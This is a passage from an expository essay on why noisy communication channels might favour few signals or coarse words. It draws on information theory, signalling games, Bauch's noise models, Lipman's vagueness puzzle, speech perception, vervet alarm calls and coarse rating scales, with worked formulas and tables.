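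The output has an average square of at most P + 1, and the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions within that limit. A Gaussian input plus Gaussian noise gives exactly that output distribution, so no other input can do better.

It is instructive to see where Smith's argument breaks down. Under a power limit, large inputs use up more of the budget, so an input has to earn its cost. The test becomes i(x) ≤ C + λ(x² − P), where λ is the price of power, again with equality at the inputs in use. For a Gaussian output, working out i(x) in natural logarithms gives

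i(x) = ½ ln(1 + P) + (x² − P) / (2(1 + P)).

With λ = 1/(2(1 + P)), the two sides are equal for every real x, which was impossible under an amplitude limit. The sender can therefore use every input.

Dytso and colleagues show that when the sender faces both limits, the best input distribution again uses finitely many values. A bounded range rules out a Gaussian input, because a Gaussian has no largest value. Without noise, a bounded range would hold any number of perfectly distinguishable inputs, so in this model the finiteness comes from the noise and the bounded range together.

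A bounded input range doesn't guarantee a finite set of best inputs for every kind of noise. *Phase Transitions of the Additive Uniform Noise Channel* (2025) reports that when noise is uniform, meaning equally likely to take any value within fixed limits, a sender with a bounded range may still need a continuum of inputs. This can happen if large inputs also carry a convex cost (one that rises ever more steeply) and the limit on total cost is binding. A finite set can also suffice without a bounded range. If the receiver can distinguish only K levels of output, K + 1 inputs are enough to reach capacity under a power limit alone, according to *Capacity of the Discrete-Time AWGN Channel Under Output Quantization* (2008).

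### Carrying information and being understood

Smith's theorem is about maximising information, whereas the players in the signalling game care about guessing correctly. These aims can conflict on this channel, so the theorem does not establish the similar claim that noise favours few messages in the game.

Take A = 2 and give each of n equally likely states its own input, evenly spaced from −2 to 2. The receiver hears a single output and guesses the nearest input. This gives a payoff of

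F = 1 + (n − 1)(2Φ(A/(n − 1)) − 1),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Inputs, used equally often | Average reliability | Payoff F | Information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 1.95 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 79% | 2.37 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 51% | 2.53 | 0.77 |
| Ever more, approaching a continuum | towards 0% | towards 2.60 | towards 0.60 |

As inputs are added, the payoff rises and the information falls. The payoff has a ceiling of 1 + 2A/√(2π), or about 1 + 0.8A, much like the ceiling for signals on a line in the evolutionary model. No finite number of inputs maximises the payoff, because each extra input still adds a little. This is the usual result for a fixed channel on which all errors are equally bad. Even at A = 1.5, where two inputs carry the most information possible, adding a third in the middle raises the payoff F from 1.87 to 2.09.

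Part of the difference comes from who sets the frequencies. Chance decides how often each state comes up in the game, while the sender in the capacity problem can use the middle input as rarely as it likes. At A = 2, the sender conveys the most information by using the middle input 14% of the time, which raises the information to 0.94 bits. However, this makes each input harder to identify from a single output. A receiver who guesses the most likely input after each output would recognise the middle one only a third of the time and would be right 86% of the time overall, compared with 98% when the sender uses only the two ends.

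The rare middle input is useful because capacity is a rate for long strings of symbols, and a receiver who waits for the whole string can use the other symbols to work out a doubtful one. An animal that has to run for a tree after one call has no other symbols to help it interpret that call.

The finite number in Smith's theorem is also a number of symbols, not messages. At A = 2, if strings of 100 uses are long enough for Shannon's theorem to be a good approximation, they can carry close to 2⁹⁴ different messages with few errors, all made from the same three inputs. In the earlier model of words, the number of symbols corresponds to the number of sounds, which that model took as given. The theorem therefore gives a reason why a noisy channel with a limited range might favour a small alphabet, even though the vocabulary can still grow.

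## Finitely many words for a continuum of states

Most of the models so far count a guess as either right or wrong. That suits a choice between a tree and a bush, but not a report of a temperature or somebody's height, where a close guess is almost as good as an exact one. There are also infinitely many possible heights, so a finite set of words cannot give each one its own name. Modelling such reports requires a game in which the players lose more the further the receiver's action is from the state. This kind of loss violates one of the two assumptions that made a larger repertoire harmless on a fixed channel.

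### Dividing up the states without noise

In *Voronoi Languages*, Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel (2009) model communication without errors. The state is a point in a convex region, such as a line segment for height or a square for two qualities. The sender has N words, and the receiver responds to each word with a point in the region. Both players lose more the farther that point is from the state. They assume N is finite on the grounds that sensations are rich and a hearer understands only a limited number of words.

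Given the receiver's points, the sender does best to use the word whose point is closest to the state. This divides the region into cells, one for each word, called a Voronoi tessellation. The cells are convex, meaning that any state between two states in a cell is also in that cell. This is because the states closer to one point than to another all lie on one side of a straight line. Given the cells, the receiver does best to choose the point in each cell with the lowest average loss. If the loss is the squared distance, that point is the mean of the states in the cell. In a *Voronoi language*, the sender and receiver both choose in this way.

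With two words and states spread evenly from 0 to 1, there is only one such language. If the boundary is at K, the means of the two cells are K/2 and (1 + K)/2. The boundary has to lie halfway between them, so K = (1 + 2K)/4, which gives K = 1/2.

An extra word always lowers the loss here, because the sender can split a cell in two and use the extra word for one of the parts. On the interval, N equal cells leave an average squared error of 1/(12N²), which falls towards zero as N grows. The most efficient language therefore uses every available word, and its coarseness comes entirely from the assumption that words are limited.

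### Adding errors

*Effects of noise on the grammar of languages* (Bauch, 2024) adds a fixed channel to this game and keeps the finite set of words. For squared loss, the receiver's best response and the total loss have simple formulas.

Write t for the state and a for the receiver's action. After hearing word w, the receiver expects a loss of

E[(t − a)² | w] = Var(t | w) + (E[t | w] − a)².

Only the second term depends on the action, so the receiver should choose a(w) = E[t | w], the mean of the state given what it has heard. The loss after hearing w is then E[t² | w] − a(w)², and averaging over all the words the receiver might hear gives

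L = E[t²] − E[a²].

The receiver's actions have the same average as the states, because the mean of the posterior means is the prior mean. Subtracting the square of that average from both terms gives

L = Var(t) − Var(a).

The players can't change the variance of the state, so they can minimise the loss only by making Var(a), the variance of the receiver's actions, as large as possible. Under babbling, Var(a) is zero, so the loss equals the variance of the state.

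Take states spread evenly from −1/2 to 1/2, which have a variance of 1/12. The sender uses A for the left half and B for the right half, and the channel swaps the two words with probability p. The halves have means of −1/4 and 1/4. A receiver who hears B should therefore choose

(1 − p) × 1/4 + p × (−1/4) = (1 − 2p)/4,

and minus that after hearing A. The loss is

L = 1/12 − (1 − 2p)²/16.

The loss is 0.021 without errors, 0.043 when the probability of error p is 0.1, and 0.083 at p = 1/2, the same as under babbling. The receiver hedges more as errors become more frequent. A receiver who ignored the errors and always chose −1/4 or 1/4 would lose 0.046 at p = 0.1, and above p = 1/4 would do worse than by ignoring the messages.

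Suppose the sender uses the two words differently, with C for states within 1/4 of the centre and NC for all the others. Hearing C makes the receiver think a central state is more likely. But the mean of the state is still zero after either word, so the receiver takes the pooling action both times and the loss stays at 1/12. Both languages carry the same amount of information, since each splits the states into equally likely halves, but only the earlier one reduces the loss, by almost half. The C/NC language is still an equilibrium, as babbling is. Bauch shows that some language beats babbling whenever the channel carries any information.

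### Similar words for similar states

The sender's choice under noise also has a simple form. Let m(v) be the average action that results from sending word v, and s(v) the variance of those actions. The expected loss from sending v in state t is

(t − m(v))² + s(v).

When the sender compares two words, the t² terms cancel, and what remains is linear in t. A straight line therefore separates the states where one word is better from those where the other is, so the cells stay convex under any kind of noise. The cell for NC comes in two separate pieces, so it could never be the sender's strict best response.

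Which word goes with which cell matters only when there are errors, and then the best choice depends on which words the receiver is likely to confuse. To measure this, Bauch uses the *Hamming distance*, the number of positions in which two strings of equal length differ. If each letter of an n-letter word over a two-letter alphabet goes wrong independently with probability p, the chance that a word turns into another at distance d is pᵈ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ. As long as p is below 1/2, closer words are easier to confuse. When errors are rare, a string that nobody uses almost certainly came from the nearest word in use, which is how an English speaker who hears "orunge" knows that the word was "orange".

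Bauch compares four languages for states spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1. All use the words AA, AB, BA and BB. Two of the languages cut the square into four smaller squares, and two cut it along its diagonals into four triangles. For each shape, one language gives opposite cells the words that differ in both letters, and the other doesn't. The formulas give these losses, compared with 0.167 for babbling:

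| Cells | Opposite cells differ in both letters? | No errors | 10% errors per letter | 20% errors per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Yes | 0.042 | 0.087 | 0.122 |
| Squares | No | 0.042 | 0.101 | 0.136 |
| Triangles | Yes | 0.056 | 0.096 | 0.127 |
| Triangles | No | 0.056 | 0.108 | 0.139 |

In the best of the four languages, the first letter stands for left or right and the second for top or bottom. This is the two-word language used once for each dimension, so its loss is exactly twice as high. If the receiver mishears one letter, it picks a neighbouring quarter, whereas in the other language with square cells it can pick the opposite corner. Above an error rate of about 6%, well-labelled triangles have a lower loss than badly labelled squares, so the choice of words can matter more than the shape of the cells.

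### Fewer uses for the words in the middle

Noise also changes the sizes of the cells when the states lie on a line, because four cells there can't all be equally far from the centre, as they can on a square. Bauch again takes the interval from −1/2 to 1/2, now with the four two-letter words, and interprets the state as a person's height compared with the average. AA means very short, AB a little below average, BA a little above average, and BB very tall.

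Without errors, each word covers a quarter of the interval. Suppose 10% of letters go wrong. When the receiver hears AB, the sender may have meant AA or BB. These two possibilities pull in opposite directions, so the receiver chooses an action closer to the centre. Its actions move from 0.375 and 0.125 on either side of the centre to 0.3 and 0.1. The sender also allows for errors, and now does best to move the outer boundaries from 0.25 to 0.16 on either side of the centre. Since the sender now means AB less often, more of the ABs the receiver hears are mistakes, and it responds to them with an action even closer to the centre. The boundaries then move to 0.14 and settle at 0.13.

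Solving for the best boundaries at other error rates gives:

| Errors per letter | States described by AB or BA | Loss with four words | Loss with only AA and BB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.005 | 0.021 |
| 10% | 26% | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| 20% | 14% | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| 40% | 2% | 0.079 | 0.079 |

The words for average people disappear only at p = 1/2, when the channel carries no information. Near that point, their share of the states is about (1 − 2p)²/2. Once the error rate reaches 20%, these words add little, but they still do no harm.

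*Effects of Noise on the Grammar of Languages* (Bauch, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, presents the language with only AA and BB as a strict equilibrium, which would mean that noise can lead players to leave words unused even with a continuum of states. This looks like a mistake. In that language, a receiver who hears AB or BA learns nothing about the state and chooses the centre. With 10% errors, a sender whose state is at the centre has an 82% chance of moving the receiver away from it by sending AA, but only an 18% chance by sending AB. Sending AB is also better in every other state within about 0.1 of the centre. The 2024 version no longer includes the example.

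The argument depends on there being states near the centre. Bauch also works through a case with just four equally likely states, −2, −1, 1 and 2, where the receiver can choose any number in between. If each state has its own word, in the order AA, AB, BA, BB, the loss is 10p(1 − p). If the sender uses AA for both negative states and BB for both positive ones, it is

2.5 − 2.25(1 − 2p)² / (1 − 2p + 2p²).

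Without errors, the four-word language has no loss and the two-word language has a loss of 0.25. The losses are equal at an error rate of about 5.3%, and above that the two-word language has the smaller loss. At 10%, the loss is 0.74 with two words and 0.90 with four. Even the best three-word language has a loss of 0.83 at that rate, so a poor choice of extra words does not fully explain the difference.

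A single error is much less harmful when AB and BA have no meaning. In the two-word language, a single error produces a string that the receiver recognises as a mistake, so the receiver makes the safe choice, zero. In the four-word language, it turns the word for −2 into the word for −1 or for 1, and the receiver can't tell that anything went wrong. The sender wouldn't use AB to mean "average" either, because no state is close enough to the centre.

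In this case, noise on a fixed channel makes a small repertoire strictly better, with no conflict of interest and no penalty for using words. The result requires a loss that grows with distance. The continuum gives weaker support to the claim that noise favours few words, because Bauch assumes a limit of four words, and errors shift their meanings without reducing their number.

### Can players learn the best language?

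As with codes, players who adapt one step at a time may stop at a language that isn't the best. They may also fail to stay at an equilibrium they have reached. Jäger and colleagues show both problems with two words and no errors. When the states form a square, the sender can divide them into two rectangular halves, with a loss of 0.104, or divide them along a diagonal, with a loss of 0.111. Both languages are strict Nash equilibria.

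We can see which one lasts by tilting the boundary a little and letting the players take turns giving best responses. The receiver moves its two points to the new means, and the sender redraws the boundary halfway between them. With rectangular halves, each round shrinks the tilt by a third. With the diagonal, each round roughly doubles a small tilt, so the players drift away from that language. Jäger and colleagues prove that the diagonal language is also unstable under the replicator dynamic, in which strategies spread in proportion to how well they do. In a strict equilibrium, no single player gains by deviating, but with a continuum of strategies a whole population can shift slightly and then keep moving away.

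Stability doesn't guarantee efficiency either. Cutting the long side of a rectangle in half is better than cutting the short side, but cutting the short side is also stable if the long side is less than about 1.22 times the length of the short side. On a 1.2 by 1 rectangle, players who settled on cutting the short side would lose 24% more than necessary, and small adjustments would bring them back to the same cut.

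Bauch extends the stability result to noisy channels. Under several standard evolutionary dynamics, the average loss never rises, so a population that starts near a locally best language stays near it. In Bauch's simulations of alternating best responses on the square, random starting points led quickly to one of the two languages with square cells, and the languages with triangles were unstable. But badly labelled squares are stable too. To correct the labels, the players would have to swap the words for two whole cells at once, and a small step towards this only causes misunderstandings. Above the 6% error rate, learning can therefore settle on a language that does worse than an unstable one.

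In all these simulations, everyone ends up with the same vocabulary, but several vocabularies can coexist in equilibrium in the model from *Quantization Games on Social Networks and Language Evolution* (Mani, Varshney and Pentland, 2020). People in this model spend part of their time describing their own surroundings and part of it listening to others. Each person has at most M words and chooses them to keep the squared error low over both kinds of experience. In equilibrium, each word stands for the average of what its user applies it to, and vocabularies overlap most among people who talk often and live in similar surroundings.

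Differences between vocabularies also cause errors. In one example, the English word "small" passes through several people and ends up as the French *grand* ("large"), although it would have become *moyen* ("medium") if the first speaker had talked directly to the last listener. Mani and colleagues show that such errors stay bounded along every chain only if its members share a vocabulary, meaning that each person's word falls inside the matching cell of everyone else. But their model explains little about how noise relates to the number of words, because it takes M as given, on the grounds that people have limited abilities, and assumes that errors in the channel are too small to push a word into the wrong cell.

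### When the receiver doesn't know how noisy the channel is

The receiver's hedge depends on knowing the error probabilities, and people rarely do. In the paper on underreaction, Bauch assumes that people know only a range of possible error rates and a set of possible error distributions, and guard against the worst case. The noise is also different, in that the word arrives intact with probability 1 − p, and otherwise a random word replaces it, whatever the sender sent. The sender can't influence what happens after an error, so it uses the word whose action is closest to the state, as it would on a perfect channel.

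In Bauch's example, a company's analysts can tell management only to lower production (L) or raise it (R). The best change in production is equally likely to be anywhere from −1/2 to 1/2. Management, the receiver, knows the probability p of an error but has no idea which word an error would produce.

Before any message arrives, management looks for a plan that limits the worst average loss. If it responds to L and R with equal and opposite changes, it doesn't matter which word errors produce, and the best size for the change is (1 − p)/4. Then the word R arrives. The worst case is now that errors always produce R, which would make this R as untrustworthy as possible. The best response under that assumption is

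(1 − p) / (4(1 + p)),

which is closer to the pooling action of zero. With p = 0.2, management planned to raise production by 0.20 but raises it by only 0.17, as if the error rate were 33%. It would have cut back in the same way after hearing L, for fear that errors always produce L, though both fears can't be right.

Bauch proves that, under squared loss, the receiver never moves further from the pooling action than it had planned after hearing any word whose worst case is that it arrived by mistake. The number of words stays the same, but the receiver's responses to them differ less.

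### Coarse words and vague words

The words of a coarse language, such as one with four words for height, can still have exact definitions. Bauch shows that, with squared loss and independent errors in each letter, a sender is almost never indifferent between two words that lead to different actions, except at a few particular error rates. There is therefore a definite height at which the sender switches from "a little above average" to "very tall". Real words are less exact, since nobody can name the height at which a person becomes tall.

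Since 1999, the economist Barton Lipman has been asking why language is vague. The full abstract of the current draft of his paper, *Why is Language Vague?* (Lipman, 2025), is "I don't know." Lipman calls a word precise if it picks out a well-defined set of things and vague if it doesn't. "Over six feet" is less informative than "six foot two", but it is just as precise.

His puzzle comes from a short proof. In the standard models, vagueness is naturally represented by a sender who randomises, so a taller person is more likely to be called "tall", but no height determines the word. The payoff from randomising is an average of the payoffs from the definite rules being mixed. At least one of those rules must do at least as well as the average, so if the players want the same thing, some precise language is at least as good as any vague one. This holds however few words there are. Bauch proves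 the same result for noisy channels.

In Lipman's own two-word example, the sender must describe Mr X to somebody who will pick him up at the airport, and this receiver can see only who is taller than whom. The best language uses one word for heights below the population median and the other for heights above it, and the receiver approaches the shortest or the tallest person accordingly. With two strangers also waiting, this works 58% of the time. There can also be an equilibrium in which the sender uses one word for middling heights and the other for both extremes. When the receiver hears the word for extremes, he has to toss a coin between the tallest and the shortest person. This language works only 43% of the time.

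The obvious defences of vagueness face objections in such models. People could apply a sharp cutoff to their impressions of height even if they can't judge heights exactly. Although "tall" means something different for a newborn and a basketball player, each meaning could have its own cutoff. Remembering all these cutoffs would be hard, but the theory then needs to explain why a vague meaning is easier to remember. Lipman notes that existing models of complexity could well explain why people use fewer words, but not why those words are vague.

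Errors in the channel don't produce the gradual boundary of a vague word either. In the two-word language with 10% errors, the chance that a listener hears B is 10% everywhere to the left of the centre and 90% everywhere to the right. The listener is less sure of the state, but the boundary is as sharp as before. With "tall", the chance that the word is used rises gradually with height. A model by Andreas Blume and Oliver Board comes closer to this kind of vagueness, because the listener doesn't know which words the speaker has available, and so can't tell whether the speaker chose a word for its meaning or because they had no better one. Lipman regards this as real progress but suspects that language is vague because people's view of the world is already vague.

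## Two words or three: the same language under two kinds of noise

In Bauch's model of heights, the words for average people stayed useful until the channel carried no information. In Nowak and Krakauer's model of single signals, adding too many calls could lower the payoff. The models differ in several ways, which makes it hard to tell which difference matters. An illustrative calculation can isolate one difference by holding the states, the loss and the similarity of the words constant and changing only what happens to a word that people stop using. On a fixed channel, listeners can still hear that word by mistake, but with repertoire-dependent noise they can't.

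Suppose the state is a person's height, distributed uniformly from −1/2 to 1/2. Both players lose the squared distance between the height and the receiver's guess. The words are "short", "average" and "tall", and any two have similarity s.

### Three words

By the similarity rule, the receiver hears the right word with probability 1/(1 + 2s) and each wrong word with probability s/(1 + 2s). The total probability of an error is therefore

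p = 2s/(1 + 2s).

The sender says "short" below −b, "tall" above b and "average" in between. Whatever the height, the receiver hears "tall" with probability at least p/2. If the sender actually says "tall", the probability is higher by k = 1 − 3p/2. Since a share 1/2 − b of heights are tall, the overall probability of hearing "tall" is

m = p/2 + k(1/2 − b) = 1/2 − p/4 − kb.

The receiver's best guess is the mean height given the word. The part of the probability that is the same for every height favours neither side, so only the extra k pulls the guess away from zero. After hearing "tall", the receiver should guess

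a = k(1/4 − b²)/(2m),

and after hearing "short", −a. After hearing "average", it should guess zero. With squared loss, the expected loss is the variance of the state minus the variance of the guesses, which gives

L = 1/12 − 2ma² = 1/12 − k²(1/4 − b²)²/(2m).

The sender can still choose b. The loss is lowest when a = 2b, so that each boundary lies halfway between two neighbouring guesses. Solving for b gives

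b = [r − √(r² − 3/4)]/3, where r = (1 + s)/(1 − s).

Without errors, b is 1/6 and each word covers a third of the heights. At s = 0.2, the receiver mishears 29% of words, b falls to 0.092, and "average" covers only 18% of the heights. The loss is then 0.0580, compared with 0.0833 for babbling.

### Two words

Now suppose the sender drops "average" and uses "short" for the lower half of the heights and "tall" for the upper half. If "average" disappears from the channel, the receiver hears the right word with probability 1/(1 + s) and guesses (1 − s)/(4(1 + s)) on either side of zero. The loss is

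L = 1/12 − ((1 − s)/(1 + s))²/16.

If the receiver can still hear "average" by mistake, the case is one that Bauch works out, with three words available and only the outer two in use. The error probability p is the same as in the three-word language, and the loss is

L = 1/12 − (2 − 3p)²/(32(2 − p)).

At s = 0.2, the receiver guesses 1/6 after "tall" in both cases. But on the fixed channel, the receiver hears "average" one time in seven. It knows this must be an error, but not which word the sender used, so it has to guess zero. These rounds account for the whole difference between the two losses.

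| Similarity s | Three words | Two words, "average" gone from the channel | Two words, "average" still heard by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0093 | 0.0208 | 0.0208 |
| 0.05 | 0.0278 | 0.0322 | 0.0345 |
| 0.1 | 0.0409 | 0.0415 | 0.0450 |
| 0.2 | 0.0580 | 0.0556 | 0.0595 |
| 0.4 | 0.0742 | 0.0719 | 0.0744 |

If dropping the third word also removes its errors, two words start to do better than three at a similarity of about 0.11. At that point, the receiver mishears 18% of words in the three-word language and 10% in the two-word language. On the fixed channel, three words are better in every row, although the benefit of the third word falls from 0.0116 without errors to 0.0015 at s = 0.2.

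Dropping the third word makes the description coarser, which raises the loss, but it also removes a word from the channel, which lowers the loss. At s = 0.2, the coarser description raises the loss by 0.0015, from 0.0580 to 0.0595, and removing the word from the channel then lowers it by 0.0040, to 0.0556. At s = 0.05, the first effect raises the loss by 0.0067 and the second lowers it by only 0.0023, so it is better to keep the third word.

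The noise doesn't have to be wholly of one kind. Suppose the unused word keeps a fraction λ of its old similarity to the words still in use, because listeners have only partly forgotten it. The loss with two words becomes

L = 1/12 − (1 − s)²/[16(1 + s)(1 + s + λs)].

Setting λ = 1 gives the fixed channel, and λ = 0 removes the word entirely. Two words beat three when λ is below about 0.58 at s = 0.2, and below about 0.89 at s = 0.4. The noisier the channel, the less thoroughly listeners have to forget a word for dropping it to help.

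Equal similarity is also a simplification, since a word for the middle of a scale may well sound or look more like its neighbours than they do like each other. If "average" has similarity s to each of the other words and those have similarity s² to each other, two words start to do better than three at almost the same point as before, just above s = 0.10. But at s = 0.2 the advantage of two words is larger than before, with a loss of 0.0301 against 0.0359 for three, because the middle word caused most of the confusion. With a fixed channel, three words are still better, since leaving "average" unused would raise the loss to 0.0387.

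### Why a fixed channel never penalises an extra word

Setting b = 0 in the three-word formula shrinks the range of "average" to zero and gives exactly the two-word loss on the fixed channel. A sender who can choose b freely therefore can't do worse by having the third word. In this example, the sender does better by using it at least occasionally whenever s is below 1.

The same reasoning works for any fixed channel. The sender can ignore an extra input that is no use, and the receiver then hears exactly what it would have heard without that input. *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels* (Nasser, 2017) gives a more general result. Suppose a sender can reproduce the pattern of errors from any input of a channel W by randomising among the inputs of another channel W′. Then, for any decoding rule, the best encoding produces no more errors on W′ than on W. A channel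 with all three words meets this condition relative to the channel with two of them, because the sender can choose never to say the third. Nasser's result counts guesses as right or wrong, but the argument about ignoring an input also holds when the loss depends on distance.

Nasser also shows that an extra input adds nothing if the probabilities of what the receiver might hear after it are a weighted average of those for the other inputs. For example, a mumble that the receiver takes for "short" half the time and "tall" the other half would add nothing. "Average" does add something, because the receiver hears "average" more often when the sender says it than when the sender says anything else.

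With repertoire-dependent noise, the argument fails because the three-word channel can no longer reproduce the two-word one, even if the speaker never uses the third word. At s = 0.2, a receiver who knows only "short" and "tall" mishears them 17% of the time. A receiver who also knows "average", and tosses a coin between "short" and "tall" whenever they hear it, gets the word wrong 21% of the time.

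Having fewer words available is different from using fewer words. In Bauch's example with four states and a fixed channel with a moderate error rate, it was better to use two of the four available strings than all four, but having the other two available did no harm. Noise on a fixed channel can therefore favour *using* fewer messages, but removing a message makes the players better off only if it also removes errors or if keeping the message directly reduces their payoffs.

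With noise, a smaller penalty is enough to make the third word not worth keeping. Suppose the players incur a penalty of 0.005 per round for keeping it, in the same units as the loss. Without errors, the word reduces the loss by 0.0116, so they should keep it. At s = 0.2 on the fixed channel, it reduces the loss by only 0.0015, so they should drop it, although they should still keep it if there were no penalty.

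### Speech sounds

Both kinds of noise affect speech. Traffic can drown out a consonant no matter which words the listener knows. An unused sound can disappear only at the second stage, when the listener matches an unclear sound to a known one.

Experiments on listening in noise support this account of the second stage. *Tests of the ratio rule in categorization* (Wills, Reimers and colleagues, 2000) describes a 1957 experiment by Clarke in which listeners identified syllables. Clarke measured how often they gave each answer when there were six possible syllables, and used this to predict their answers when there were only three. The prediction assumed that removing an option leaves the ratios between the other answers unchanged. If a listener answers *ba* 60% of the time, *da* 20% and *ga* 20%, then without *ga* they should answer *ba* 75% of the time and *da* 25%. The similarity rule also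 keeps the ratios between the remaining answers unchanged when a word is removed from the language.

Ninety-five percent of Clarke's predictions were within 0.1 of the observed probabilities. That is a fairly loose fit, because in the calculation at s = 0.2, dropping a word raises the chance of hearing another correctly by only 0.12, from 0.71 to 0.83. Wills and colleagues also point out that such studies didn't test the rule against any alternative.

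One alternative to the similarity rule goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. In his theory, each possible answer has a strength that varies randomly from one occasion to the next, and people choose the strongest. The two theories often make similar predictions, but when an option is removed, they can differ on how the answers it would have received are split among the remaining options. In Thurstone's theory, too, removing an option can only make the remaining answers more frequent, so the noise would still depend on the repertoire even if the similarity rule got the exact probabilities wrong.

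The rule sometimes gets them wrong. De Soete (1984), in *On the Validity of Luce's Similarity Choice Model for Confusion Data*, tested a more flexible version of it on ten published tables of confusions. This version allows for people favouring some answers over others but still treats confusion as symmetric, so that A resembles B as much as B resembles A. The tables systematically violated that symmetry. A single number s for each pair of sounds is therefore too simple for some real confusions, and the threshold of 0.11 shouldn't be taken as an estimate for any language.

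Listeners in Clarke's experiment knew which syllables were possible, but listeners in ordinary conversation have to consider a much larger set. *Interactions between Cognition and Hearing Aid Compression Release Time* discusses work by Clopper, Pisoni and Tierney, who argue that a listener with no list of options must compare a word with every candidate in memory, while a listener with a list makes only a few comparisons. They add that a list helps less when the words on it sound alike. In conversation, a word that speakers have stopped using may therefore keep causing errors until listeners forget it or stop expecting it, which could take a generation.

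When a sound disappears, speakers may also offset some of the gain by pronouncing the remaining sounds less carefully, since there is more room between them. The similarity rule assumes that those sounds stay as they were. *Native Language Influence on Brass Instrument Performance* used ultrasound to compare the tongue positions of trombonists who spoke Tongan or New Zealand English. Tongan has fewer vowels, and its speakers varied more in how they produced them. This fits the idea that sounds spread out to fill the available space, but a comparison of two languages can't show that having fewer vowels caused the variation.

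### Alarm calls

For alarm calls, the fixed channel looks more realistic in the short run, because animals can keep using a sound after it stops being a warning. Vervet monkeys make sounds similar to their predator calls when they fight. Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015), in *Vervets revisited*, measured the acoustic features of these calls and had a statistical classifier sort them by context. The classifier got 98.7% right when they included only the calls that females gave to predators, but accuracy fell to 71.4% when they added similar-sounding calls from fights.

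The leopard calls remained distinct, but some calls made during fights resembled the snake or eagle calls. If vervets stopped using the eagle call as a warning, they would presumably still make a similar sound when fighting, and a listener could still confuse it with the snake call. Price and colleagues also cite evidence that the acoustic structure of primate calls is largely innate. A troop therefore can't remove a call from its channel by agreeing not to use it.

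The classifier's own errors depend on the repertoire, though. It labelled fewer of the same eagle calls correctly once it also had to consider fights. Monkeys need not have this difficulty, because they know more about the situation than the classifier does. In *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023) studied a bark that males give both to predators on the ground and during fights between groups. They played a male's bark to eight females, once during an encounter with another group and once when there was no encounter. The females spent less time looking towards the loudspeaker and were less vigilant during the encounters.

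The original context of the recorded bark (an encounter with a predator or a fight) made no detectable difference, although eight animals are too few to rule out a small effect. The females seem to have used the situation in which they heard the bark to decide what it was likely to mean. A call that listeners can rule out in some situations may cause few errors there, even though it remains in the repertoire.

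Repertoire-dependent noise is more plausible over evolutionary time, because selection can change both the calls that animals make and the sounds that their brains treat as calls. Later generations could stop listening for a call that had disappeared. The error limit could therefore help to explain why a species evolved few calls, but it is less useful for predicting what a troop would gain if its members suddenly stopped making one of them.

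### Written scales

On a written scale, the noise depends on which words are available. Suppose a form offers "poor", "fair" and "good", and a hurried reader sometimes mistakes one for another. If a new form offers only "poor" and "good", a reader who knows this has no reason to read either word as "fair". Removing the middle option could therefore make the ratings more informative if the words were easy enough to confuse.

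Now suppose the ratings are numbers and the errors are typing mistakes. Even if the scale is restricted to 1 and 5, a typist can still enter a 3 by accident. The reader will recognise the mistake and may fall back on a middling judgement, as the receiver did on hearing "average". Because banning 3 doesn't change the channel, it brings no gain that the rater couldn't get by choosing not to use 3. A form that rejected a 3 and prompted the typist to try again would change the channel, because the 3 would no longer reach the reader.

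The closest experimental evidence comes from pictures rather than ratings. Wills and colleagues taught people to sort grids of symbols into three categories, then let half of them choose among all three and the other half between only two. Their answers contradicted the constant-ratio rule, if the evidence for a category depends only on how many of its symbols are in the grid. A model in which the options compete and the strongest wins explained the answers better. So the similarity rule may give the wrong error rates for a shortened scale, even if readers do stop seeing the options removed from it.

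## Ratings that can be misread, and coarse language from costs

Films, bonds and student essays vary in quality by small degrees, but their ratings usually come in a few steps. One explanation is a conflict of interest. For example, Goel and Thakor, in *Information reliability and welfare*, trace coarse credit ratings to the differing goals of the firms that issue debt and the investors who buy it. Martel, Van Wesep and Van Wesep (2022), in *Ratings and Cooperative Information Transmission*, show that coarse ratings can also arise when the rater and the reader want exactly the same thing, if the reader may misinterpret the rating. They attribute this to a trade-off between precision and reliability, since a discrete message is less precise but easier to interpret.

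Bauch's model gave the players only four words for height, so it could not explain why there were so few. To explain that, we have to start with a continuous scale and show that the players do better when they divide it into steps.

### Misreading a continuous scale

A simple example, separate from the model of Martel and colleagues, shows how this can happen. A critic rates films by marking a point on a line from 0 to 100, and a film's true quality is equally likely to be anywhere on it. A reader misjudges the mark's position by up to 12.5 points in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. The critic and the reader each lose the squared difference between the film's quality and the reader's estimate.

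Suppose the critic always marks the true quality. A reader who sees the mark at 60 knows only that the quality is between 47.5 and 72.5, and the average loss over such a range is 25²/12, or about 52. The reader does a little better near the ends of the line, because no film is worse than 0 or better than 100. The overall average loss is 45.6.

Now suppose the critic uses only the points 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, one for each fifth of the quality range. A reader who sees a mark at 60 knows it is really at 50, since a mark at 25 or 75 could never look like 60, so the reader can correct every misreading. The only remaining uncertainty is where the film lies within its fifth, and the loss is 20²/12, or 33.3. If nobody misread a mark, the loss would still be 33.3 with the five ratings, but zero with the continuous scale.

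If the largest misreading is δ points, neighbouring ratings have to be 2δ apart to be safe, so 1 + 100/(2δ) of them fit on the line. For values of δ that make this a whole number, the losses are:

| Largest misreading | Ratings that fit | Loss with these ratings | Loss if the critic marks the true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| 12.5 | 5 | 33.3 | 45.6 |
| 25 | 3 | 92.6 | 156.3 |
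| 50 | 2 | 208.3 | 416.7 |

The advantage of steps grows with the noise, from 13% of the loss in the first row to half of it in the last. The number of steps also matters. With misreadings of up to 12.5 points, four ratings give a loss of 52.1, because they are coarser than they need to be. Six evenly spaced ratings give a loss of 45.0 even with the best boundaries, because some misreadings leave the reader unsure which of two neighbouring ratings was sent.

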